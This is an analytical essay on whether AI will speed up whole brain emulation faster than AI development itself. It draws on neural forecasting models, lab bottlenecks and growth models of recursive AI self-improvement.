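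Nobody trained the early layers to behave like a retina, so it would be unfair to call the mismatch a failure of the model. Bertram and colleagues also examined only one model with a limited set of patterns. But their result is what one would expect, because the training depended only on whether the network's outputs were correct, not on how it produced them.

The model is also narrow. The MICrONS version covers about a thousandth of the mouse's neurons, all excitatory and in the visual cortex. Its training data came from mice watching a screen under a microscope. Activity that varies between a mouse's viewings of the same clip counts mostly as noise in the accuracy score, though some of it may come from the mouse's thoughts or from other parts of its brain.

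Finally, the model stops learning when training ends because its weights are then fixed. Its recurrent part retains information about recent frames, but a clip has no lasting effect however often it plays. Even the two-hour fish recording includes some learning. In the first task, the computer changed how far each swimming movement carried the fish, and the fish adjusted its effort. A forecasting model might learn the pattern of activity during this adjustment without having any part that changes the way a synapse does.

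### What a perturbation test would add

A perturbation test deliberately changes something in the brain and checks whether the model predicted the effect. Suppose neurons A and B both respond to upward movement. In one model, A drives B, and in another, A and B respond to the same feature independently. Both models predict the same responses to every video, but if an experimenter silences A with light, the first predicts that B will respond less and the second predicts no change in B.

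Wang's model doesn't include interactions between neurons. Neither does the ZAPBench model that forecasts each neuron from its own past, yet it scored about as well as models that allow neurons to interact. So a good forecasting score can't show that a model has the right connections, or any connections.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* sets out a way to check this in its simulated zebrafish, where the true mechanism is known. If aᵢ(t) is the activity of neuron i at time t, one can calculate

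Jᵢⱼ = ∂aᵢ(t + 1) / ∂aⱼ(t),

which is how much a small nudge to neuron j changes neuron i one step later. The test compares these numbers in the trained model with those in the simulated fish, and also follows how the effect of a nudge spreads over time. In a model that forecasts each neuron from its own past, every Jᵢⱼ between different neurons is zero.

The same study proposes that for real brains, where the true numbers are unknown, a model has probably learned the right mechanism if it predicts well under a kind of stimulus it wasn't trained on. Wang's results give reason to doubt this, because that model predicted responses to several new kinds of stimulus even though its neurons cannot affect one another. New stimuli test whether a model captures what each neuron responds to, but not how the neurons produce the response.

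Researchers have run some tests on living animals. In 2019, Edgar Walker and colleagues used a model of mouse visual cortex to design images that should strongly excite chosen neurons, then showed them to the mice whose data had trained the model. The images excited those neurons more than control images did. This is a demanding test of prediction because the images were unlike anything in the training data. However, the experiment changed only what the mice saw.

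In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple simulation of the fruit fly's brain from its wiring and the likely chemical signal of each cell. They activated neurons in the simulation to predict which ones would set off the motor neurons for feeding, and experiments that switched on those neurons in real flies supported the predictions. They had not trained the simulation to reproduce recordings, and it would probably do badly on a test like ZAPBench, but it can represent the activation of chosen neurons, which Wang's model cannot.

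Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of Wang's model or of the ZAPBench forecasters. Zanichelli and colleagues want the field to judge emulations by their responses to controlled perturbations and their behaviour in a body, as well as by how well they predict activity. Each such test needs a living animal with light-sensitive neurons, so it takes far longer than computing a benchmark score.

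### The debate over prediction and the body

In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated these models in *The Journal of Neuroscience*. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they disagreed about whether a model that predicts brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether that explanation requires a model of the body.

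Serre and Pavlick (2025) had raised the first question a year earlier in *From Prediction to Understanding*. The best evidence for a yes is that the weights of Wang's model helped to reveal a rule about which neurons connect, and a person can state and test that rule without the model. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* argues more generally that neural activity seems to follow common rules that a machine can learn, because some of these models partly carry over to new species, brain regions and tasks. The essay leaves open whether people will be able to understand those rules. The rules may also be less general than they look, since *POCO* found that pooling data from different species did not help.

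The argument for answering no is that a network can predict neural activity well using a mechanism the brain doesn't use, as Bertram and colleagues found. Someone who studied the network's readout to learn how the cortex works would wrongly conclude that the cortex contains clusters of identical cells.

On the second question, The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that the body shapes what the brain does. One of its examples is that an animal's movements change what it senses next. Wang's model lacks this feedback. It needs the real mouse's eye position and running speed as inputs, so its output can't affect where the eyes point or what visual input comes next.

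In Wang's tests, removing the correction for eye position lowered accuracy by only 2.3%, and removing running speed and pupil size lowered it by only 2.8%. These figures probably understate how much the body matters when a mouse explores a room, because a mouse with its head fixed can't do much to change what it sees.

Adding a body doesn't guarantee a better model either. Brunton's own group made a simulated fly walk with a worm's connectome by training the program that linked the two. A model can therefore behave convincingly in a body for the wrong reasons, just as it can when predicting neural activity.

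The argument about explanation matters less for emulation than for neuroscience in general. Sandberg and Bostrom thought people could emulate a brain without understanding it. But emulation requires a model whose parts affect one another as the brain's do, and neither accurate prediction nor realistic behaviour is enough to show that a model meets this requirement.

The Transmitter reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that brain models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. That is a large sum for neuroscience but very little by the standards of AI development. In 2026, Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or started building foundation models of human or mouse brains.

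### How far AI progress carries over

Mineault (2026) writes in *The Future of the Brain, past and present* that neuroscience has better atlases, tools and models partly because it could build on advances in AI. Models of neural activity benefit directly from these advances. For example, part of the ZAPBench video model's design comes from an AI weather forecaster. A better way to train networks on video may also improve predictions of activity in the mouse visual cortex, even if its inventor never worked on neuroscience.

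Coding agents help here about as much as they do in machine learning, because researchers in both fields change code, train a model and check its score. They may help more here, because researchers at AI companies often wait for large clusters of chips, whereas the agent in *Aster* needed one cheap chip for a few days. For this part of neuroscience, the relative speed-up should be close to one and could be lower.

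It is less clear how far improved methods can raise accuracy with the same recordings. Using the data behind the best earlier model of its kind, Wang's design was 25–46% more accurate than that model, so methods matter. But Wang and colleagues attribute most of their improvement to having more data. Removing individual refinements from the network usually reduced accuracy by less than 3%. The choice of error measure for training had the largest effect, at 9.6%.

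AI tools speed up a project less when it needs new animals. Suppose a laboratory takes 17 days from surgery to the last recording, as the MICrONS team did, and then spends 60 days building a model. An agent that does the modelling ten times as fast cuts the total from 77 days to 23, a speed-up of 3.3. If the laboratory then tests the model by perturbing neurons in a second mouse, which takes another 17 days, the total falls from 94 days to 40, a speed-up of 2.4. Each further round of testing adds 17 days that the agent can't shorten, and the laboratory will need more than one round if the model turns out to have the wrong connections.

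## Whether decades of biology can be done in years

AI can't make a mouse heal faster, but a sufficiently good system might reduce the number of mice needed. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) makes the best-known case that AI could transform biology despite the time experiments take. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was writing about "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that could run as millions of copies and direct laboratory work.

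Present systems come close to powerful AI in some fields but not in others. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has settled open problems in mathematics, while biologists and chemists are still waiting for it to arrive. Powerful AI would itself count as human-level de novo AI, so it would arrive too late to help emulation finish first.

### Amodei's argument

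Amodei lists five things that can limit what more intelligence achieves, much as a shortage of planes limits what more pilots can do for an air force: the speed of the physical world, data, the intrinsic unpredictability of some systems, human constraints such as laws and clinical trials, and the laws of physics. These limits are strong at first. Over time, Amodei expects intelligence to make it possible to work around all of them except the laws of physics, for instance through experiments in a dish that replace those on live animals.

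The optimism rests on Amodei's view that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries are usually tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and optogenetics. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel.

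Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and that biology would make the next 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 years. He allows that even 1,000 years of progress might be possible in 5–10 years, but is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one.

Making big discoveries ten times as often would not be enough to speed up progress tenfold. If big discoveries account for half of progress and the two halves simply add up, the total rate would rise 5.5 times, and 50–100 years of progress would take 9–18. To reach tenfold, the routine work that turns a discovery into results would also have to go much faster. For example, Ed Boyden's group at MIT introduced expansion microscopy in 2015, but it took until 2025 for researchers to trace densely packed neurons with it. Some of that decade was unavoidable waiting and some was thinking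 that cleverer people could have done sooner, but nobody knows the proportions. The CRISPR example has a similar weakness, since it is easy to spot an overlooked idea once someone has shown that it works.

By Amdahl's law, a field can do 50 years' work in five only if its longest chain of steps that must follow one another takes no more than five years. Each mouse experiment takes at least nine weeks, even with 50 microscopes and instant analysis, so about 29 can follow one another in five years. Amodei's prediction holds for emulation only if the longest chain of experiments is no longer than that.

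Amodei expects neuroscience to produce cures for most mental illness and improvements in ordinary thinking. Part of his case is that artificial networks are much easier to experiment on than brains, and that some of what researchers learn from them also applies to brains. For example, AI researchers found a mechanism in an artificial network that others later found in mice. Neuroscience can therefore benefit from faster progress in machine learning, though researchers still had to check for the mechanism in mice.

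### Slow cells, missing data and awkward animals

McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, the most detailed early reply, came out a few weeks later. McCarty shares the original essay's hope but thinks it passes too quickly over the tools biologists would need. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a step in most molecular biology, takes up to a week, and human cells divide about once a day.

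Biologists can sometimes save time by choosing an organism that grows faster. *E. coli*, the usual laboratory bacterium, doubles in about 20 minutes at best, while a salt-marsh bacterium called *Vibrio natriegens* doubles in 9.4 minutes. Neuroscientists similarly use flies, which become adults about ten days after the eggs are laid, or six-day-old zebrafish. Faster organisms are fine for testing methods, but they don't help with questions about how a mammal's synapses change over months.

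Bad data is a separate problem, because more intelligence can't recover what an instrument never recorded. Amodei agrees that biology is short of clean data that isolates one effect from thousands of others. McCarty's example is that, without trying it, nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene put into *E. coli* will produce a working protein. Most methods also show a cell at only one moment, but biologists need to know how it changes. Brain emulation has the same problem, because an electron microscope images a synapse only once, after death.

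Robots would help with labour, but laboratory work often produces surprises that they aren't programmed to notice. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, on a project at the Crick Institute in London that kept failing. It took six months to discover that a chemical was leaching from a rubber gasket into the cells' dish. James Zou, who builds automated virtual laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that robots are mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

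### Fewer rounds, or none

A common reply is that AI can make each experiment more informative. According to *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), AI can compare old results with competing hypotheses on a scale no person could match, and so improve the design of the next experiment even where physical work limits the speed of research.

Designing experiments better could save a lot of time. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules for how a synapse changes and exactly one is right. A laboratory that tests them one by one will need about 500 experiments on average. If it can design each experiment so that half of the remaining candidates predict one result and half predict another, it needs ten. At nine weeks per experiment, that is 21 months instead of 86 years. The real gain would be smaller, because no competent laboratory would test the rules one by one. The calculation also assumes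 that the right rule is on the list and that every result is clear. Noisy results mean repeating experiments, though a laboratory with enough animals can run the repeats at the same time.

Running experiments in parallel can replace some of this cleverness. With 1,000 groups of animals, the laboratory could test every candidate in a single round. But with either approach, the laboratory has to see an unexpected result before it can plan experiments based on it.

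Simulation could avoid the waiting altogether. McCarty hopes for a "virtual cell" accurate enough to replace many experiments, but thinks biologists must first do a great many real experiments to build it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the LessWrong memo, estimates that growing a neuron, stimulating it, killing it and measuring its molecules would cost $30–100, while simulating the molecules in one small part of a synapse over minutes or hours would cost $20,000 to $2 million in computing. A simulation shows every moment rather than just the last, so it might be worth 10 to 100 real measurements, but by the memo's estimate it is still 10 to 1,000 times worse value for money at present. Very capable AI could make the most difference here, because better algorithms could make simulation cheaper, while the neuron will take just as long to grow. The simulation would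 still need accurate reaction rates, which come from experiments.

### What scientists report so far

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (early 2026), Amodei repeated that powerful AI might be only one or two years away and pointed to METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. That finding is evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, but METR's tasks are mostly software, so it is weak evidence of what powerful AI will do for biology. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) accepts the direction of such predictions but is "cautiously ambivalent" about their size.

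Critics have focused on the later stages of research. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, discusses two AI systems that did weeks or months of reading, hypothesis-building and data analysis in hours, but doubts that this makes science as a whole any faster. *How AI could slow scientific progress* compares producing papers faster to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth. Even Google DeepMind, which builds such systems, names checking AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in *Conjecture Machines* (2026).

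The best evidence on current tools is a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, reported by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) in *AI in Science*. Respondents reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

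Saving seven hours out of a 40-hour week speeds a researcher up by a factor of about 1.2. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the saving on checking the AI's work. If the seven hours don't already exclude that checking time, someone who spends exactly a quarter of them on checking speeds up by a factor of about 1.15.

The growing backlog is consistent with AI making ideas easier to generate without making tests much faster, but it is only weak evidence of this. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the waiting hypotheses, and a list can grow just because adding to it takes no effort. Hall also notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. If so, the estimate of hours saved would be too high for scientists in general.

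The survey covers all sciences, but fields differ in how they check predictions. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) quotes Codreanu as saying that computational fields can complete the whole research loop on a computer. In laboratory fields, checking a prediction often means doing the experiment. Health and life scientists reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking.

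Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) finds a similar pattern in about 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), scientists used Claude two to four times as much as their working time would predict for the fifth of tasks best suited to AI, and hardly at all for the fifth least suited, which includes most physical work. In the study's economic model, present AI capabilities roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. Output in those fields would rise 15- or 16-fold if AI did every non-physical step. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

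Anthropic's economists present these as scenarios rather than forecasts, and the company sells the tool. But the limit set by physical work matters more than the exact figures. Under Amdahl's law, the gain would be 16-fold if about 6% of the work were physical, but could not exceed threefold if a third of it were.

Liao and colleagues report that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that Liao and colleagues asked 250 people about an imaginary discovery ten years away, so the result measures expectations and not speed.

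If AI tools speed up neuroscience by a factor of 1.2 and AI development by a factor of 1.3 to 2, the relative speed-up is 1.1 to 1.7. But the 1.2 figure is for individual researchers. If lab work is becoming their bottleneck, the speed-up for neuroscience as a field is lower and the relative speed-up is higher.

### Designing proteins with a language model

Protein design shows how AI can help when a laboratory test is slow but easy to run many times at once. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, GPT-6.2 reasoned and wrote code to work out the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to stick to five human target proteins. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test.

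OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 designs and found evidence of binding in 35 (10.9%), including at least one for each target. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, though comparisons between separate experiments are only rough. GPT-6 models did better on the easier task of rewriting the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), where 128 of 182 new versions bound their target.

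Raising the hit rate from 11% to 19% saves a laboratory money but hardly any time, because it can test all its designs together. If every design has the same independent chance of working, the laboratory needs 20 designs at the lower rate for a 90% chance of at least one that works, and 11 at the higher rate. The difference would matter much more to a neuroscientist who needed 20 mice instead of 11, because each mouse needs surgery.

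The result could still matter for emulation, because the glowing indicators that reveal neural activity are proteins. A brighter voltage indicator would be the kind of measuring tool that Amodei thinks drives biology. But Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that binding is only the first step for a drug, and an indicator also has to do more than bind. It has to change its brightness within about a millisecond inside a living neuron, without harming the cell. Researchers would have to test candidates in cultured cells and then in animals, which is slower.

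### The shortest route to a human emulation

The LessWrong memo is about how long a human emulation would take if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all kinds of thinking, arrived tomorrow. Its author worked with Claude Opus 4.6, says the ideas are their own, and edited the main text extensively. Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed cost estimates, so those deserve more caution.

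Under the memo's assumptions, tracing, proofreading and data analysis would take almost no time or effort. The remaining steps are physical, and most have to happen in order.

| Step | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalization | Finding the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Mouse validation | Scanning a mouse brain, emulating it and checking its behaviour | 2–4 months |
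| Human scan | Preserving, cutting, staining and imaging one brain | 2–4 months |

The memo's very optimistic estimate of the total is roughly six months, and it says the work could easily take more than twelve. Its ranges for the individual steps add up to 7 to 20 months, so finishing in six would require some steps to overlap.

Functionalization is the least certain step. Biologists understand fairly well how a neuron responds from one millisecond to the next. They know much less about how synapses change over hours and days, which is how a brain learns. The memo proposes growing human neurons from stem cells, stimulating them in different ways, and then preserving them to measure what changed. Each batch takes one to three months to mature. The optimistic case relies mostly on molecular simulations and needs two batches, one to find the rules of synaptic change and one to check them. If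 the simulations aren't good enough, the estimate rises to three or four batches and 6–12 months.

That is few attempts at a problem nobody has solved for even one type of neuron. The memo's rough guess is that it might take from a million measurements, costing about $100 million, to 100 million or more, costing $5–10 billion. With enough money, researchers can make all the measurements at once, but only if they know in advance what to measure. Neurons in a dish may also follow different rules from neurons in a brain. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* disputes the wider assumption, shared by Sandberg and Bostrom, that people can emulate a brain without working out what its parts are for. If that criticism is right, each batch of measurements is likely to raise questions that need another batch. Eight batches at three months each would take two years.

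The two months allowed for the mouse are also tight. If nothing goes wrong, that is enough time to scan one brain and compare the emulation with recordings of the animal. But the memo's own forecast includes at least one or two iterations, each taking weeks to months. Checking learning takes even longer. To find out whether an emulated mouse changes over three months as a real one does, researchers have to watch a real mouse for three months. They could do this while the neurons are growing, but if the emulation then fails because they forgot to measure something, they have to start again with another mouse.

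The memo's plan for scanning a human brain uses expansion microscopy. Technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million one-cubic-millimetre blocks and process and image thousands at a time, with each block taking four or five days. Finishing in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes. That figure assumes a method with the sharpness of one existing method and the speed of another, which is 56 times faster but not yet sharp enough. At the sharper method's current speed, the job would take about 900,000 microscopes.

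Imaging the brain in two months instead of a year would take six times as many of the faster microscopes, or 96,000. At the memo's price of $50,000–100,000 each for parts, they would cost $4.8–9.6 billion, which is consistent with its overall figure of about $10 billion for equipment. The world currently makes a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. Under the memo's plan, factories would build the rest during functionalization, but functionalization is supposed to show which molecules the microscopes must detect. If detecting them requires four rounds of staining rather than one, the scan would take about four times as long or need four times as many microscopes.

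X-rays might avoid the slicing. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* cites an estimate by Logan Collins that a particle accelerator could image a human brain in about a year of continuous work, and a mouse brain in a few hours. According to the memo, however, researchers have only demonstrated such a method on tiny specimens, at a rate that would take millions of years for a human brain. Collins's figure is a projection, while the memo's describes present practice, so whether X-rays can reach the speed he projects depends on engineering nobody has done. If he is right, imaging a human brain with X-rays would take longer than under the memo's plan, but repeated tests on mice would be much quicker.

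The memo quotes Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation, the late 2040s. Doing some twenty years of work in one year would be a speed-up of about 20, double what Amodei expects for biology as a whole. Amodei was more cautious about this goal, writing that uploading a mind is almost certainly possible in principle but probably out of reach within 5–10 years of powerful AI. The memo's estimate of six to twelve months is compatible with his view because it assumes that almost every experiment works and that someone has already paid for the equipment. If researchers discovered a single wrong rule for how synapses change only after the human scan, they would have to scan another brain, since the first would no longer exist.

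## Whether speed-ups compound in each field

An AI company can use each new model to help build the next one, so its speed-up may keep growing. Neuroscience laboratories also get better tools every year, but most of those tools come from AI companies and microscope makers, and a finished experiment does little to make the next one faster. Over several years, this difference could matter more than the current gap between the two fields' speed-ups.

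Speed-ups compound when a gain in a field's output makes that field's later progress faster. This loop is easy to see in AI development. Anthropic says its staff first wrote all their code themselves, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and now have agents write whole files. Models are also getting better at choosing what to do next. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models released in 2025 did so 50% of the time. But such a loop speeds up progress only if it outweighs the tendency for new ideas to get harder to find.

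### The growth equation

Economists often describe technological progress with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β).

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles if a new method reaches the same capability with half the training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by one measure, the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, has fallen 700-fold in seven years. R is research effort, which includes the work of people and AI systems and can include computing power for experiments. The constant δ only sets the units.

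The exponent λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, because people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

g = δ · R^λ · A^(−β).

If β is 0.4 and R never changes, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about a quarter. AI companies have kept growth going by adding people and chips.

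Now suppose that better AI also does more research, so that R = R₀ · A^η. A 1% rise in efficiency then adds η% to research effort, and the growth rate becomes

g = δ · R₀^λ · A^(λη − β).

The growth rate rises with efficiency, A, only if λη is greater than β. Each gain in efficiency adds λη to the growth rate through extra research and subtracts β by using up the easier ideas. If λη/β is above 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips.

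For example, let λ be 0.6 and η be 1, and suppose A first doubles in six months.

| | Ideas get harder slowly (β = 0.4) | Ideas get harder quickly (β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| λη/β | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| First doubling of A | 6 months | 6 months |
| Tenth doubling of A | 1.7 months | 21 months |
| All ten doublings | 2.9 years | 10.1 years |

In the first case, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than four years. That can't happen, so at some point the ideas must run out or something else must hold progress back. The equation can therefore describe at most the start of an acceleration.

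Feedback also helps a great deal below the threshold. With β at 0.8, the tenth doubling alone takes 21 months with feedback, but would take over 73 years if research effort never grew.

### How close AI development is to the threshold

Researchers can't observe λ and β separately, but they can infer the ratio from past growth. If A grew at a steady rate while research effort, R, also grew, the effects of λ and β must have cancelled out, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates in which both A and R tripled every year, which makes the ratio 1. With that ratio, AI development would be exactly at the threshold if AI did all the research and a 1% gain in efficiency supplied 1% more research effort.

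People still do much of the work, so whether progress accelerates by itself depends on how much research effort a better model adds. Tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about seven points. For progress to accelerate by itself, those seven points must at least triple research effort, which works out to an increase of roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

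The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as fast. Spread over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, and conclude that the feedback can't yet sustain an acceleration.

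That conclusion could easily be wrong. The fourfold figure is for labour, and in Greenblatt's formula, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, it multiplies overall research effort by only 2.1, or 5% per point. But 5% is an average over 16 points, and the rate may have changed along the way. If all of the gain came in the last eight points, the recent rate is 10% per point.

The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and published estimates range from 1.5 to ten times a year. If research effort tripled every year, the threshold is 42% per point at the lowest estimate and 7% at the highest. Effort may have grown faster than that lately, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

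Two researchers who co-wrote the paper, writing for METR (2026) in July, called the calibration "very loose". They listed several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade, but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Tadepalli splits the threshold between capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much work it does per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs returns above 1 on both. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability (range 0.60–8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45–2.52).

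Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Both conditions held in 0% of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model includes only the chips that run AI researchers. Including the chips needed for experiments and training would probably lower the 49%.

An acceleration can also end because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose two kinds of computation each account for half the cost of training, and AI research makes one of them almost free. Overall efficiency then roughly doubles and stops improving. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also point out that the loop needs only the skills used in AI research, so an AI system could get much better at optimising code without improving nearly as fast at the other things human-level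 AI would have to do.

### Forecasts that include the feedback

Kwa's forecasting model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), uses the same growth equation and divides research effort into labour and computing power. If AI can do a share f of the tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and their labour counts for 1/(1 − f) times as much. The share rises along an S-shaped curve as AI improves but never reaches 100%.

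In the median simulation, AI does 99% of AI research and development by 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its present level by 2035. Much of that increase comes from growth in chips, which Kwa takes as given. At 99% automation, human labour counts for 100 times as much, but labour has an exponent of about 0.1 to 0.35 in this model, so research speeds up by a factor of only 1.6 to 5.

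Kwa deliberately left out of the model any way for progress to accelerate without accelerating inputs. So AI could do nearly all of its own research by the early 2030s even if the feedback never becomes strong enough to sustain acceleration on its own. That date depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly better AI models lead to more automation. Most of the parameter values are educated guesses.

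The model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The full version has 33 parameters instead of eight, and it treats research taste, the judgement needed to choose good experiments, as a separate skill. Kwa found that changing one of its parameters could move the date at which AI automates coding from 2028 to 2049.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use METR's measurements at Anthropic to estimate that AI is speeding up AI development 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. The term means roughly an AI system that a company would choose over a team of the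 world's best human researchers working without AI.

Selecting simulations this way assumes both METR's estimate and the structure of the model are right. A result in the top 4% of a forecast is a reason to doubt one or the other, and Lifland and colleagues say they could not determine why the model had been wrong. If the true speed-up is 1.3, at the bottom of the range for AI development, the discrepancy between the forecast and the result is much smaller.

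The forecast depends less on compounding than one might expect. When the forecasters extended the recent pace with no further acceleration, they got July or September 2027. They changed their views mostly because of how fast models are improving now.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra drew a more dramatic conclusion from the measured doubling. If researchers at Anthropic now work about ten times as fast, they do almost a year's work at the old pace in a month, and better models should shorten that time again. What Cotra calls the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

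Simple arithmetic, not Cotra's own, shows how a doubling could lead there. At twice the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months. If each such step doubles the pace again, the next steps take three months, then one and a half, and the whole series takes 12 months. If each step raises the pace by only 20%, the series takes three years. If harder ideas cancel the gain completely, every step still takes six months.

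Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so the speed-up of each researcher has to keep rising just to hold progress at double the old pace, and it has to rise faster still for the extrapolation to work. The extrapolation also holds only if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, chip supply doesn't limit progress, and progress on well-specified tasks carries over to the rest of what a superintelligence would need. A single change in slope can't show whether the pace will double again or stay where it is.

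People who know this evidence well still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Futures Project's update, put the chance above 50%.

### Whether chips hold the loop back

The main objection to all of these forecasts is that AI researchers learn by running experiments, and thinking can't replace the chips that experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing for final training runs and 90% for experiments.

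How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of 1. With the same chips, ten times the labour makes research 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it 12.6 times as fast. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the weights are the same, ten times the labour only doubles the pace. No amount of labour can then raise the pace above 2.2 times its original level, so a loop that runs entirely on AI labour would stop accelerating as it neared that limit.

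Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from changes in the price of labour relative to computing power. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive, or asking managers how much more they could do with twice as much of each.

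One reply to the objection is that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples, those chips can train three times as many models of a given standard. Another reply is that the supply of chips is growing. The world's AI computing capacity increases about 3.3-fold a year, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Progress that relies on new chips isn't self-sustaining in the strict sense, but it still brings human-level AI closer. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further.

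*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) supports part of each position. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated the number. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims are compatible because finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which require compute.

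Epoch AI describes the same progress as "dominated by scale" and notes that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Its figures cover a longer period and many companies. But outsiders have little reliable data on training compute since 2024, so Kaplan is better placed to know what Anthropic has done recently.

If Anthropic reached its present capabilities with less training compute than people thought, its algorithms must have improved faster than people thought. Faster improvement would lower the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration, unless Anthropic's spending on experiments grew just as fast.

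A subtler version of the objection is that many algorithms are worthwhile only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence from Gundlach and colleagues on the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Compared with an older design, it cut the computing needed about sixfold for training runs of 10^15 operations, 28-fold at 10^17 and, by extrapolation, 91-fold at the scale of its first use in 2017. If the supply of chips had stayed at the level needed for the smallest of these runs, most of the gain would never have appeared.

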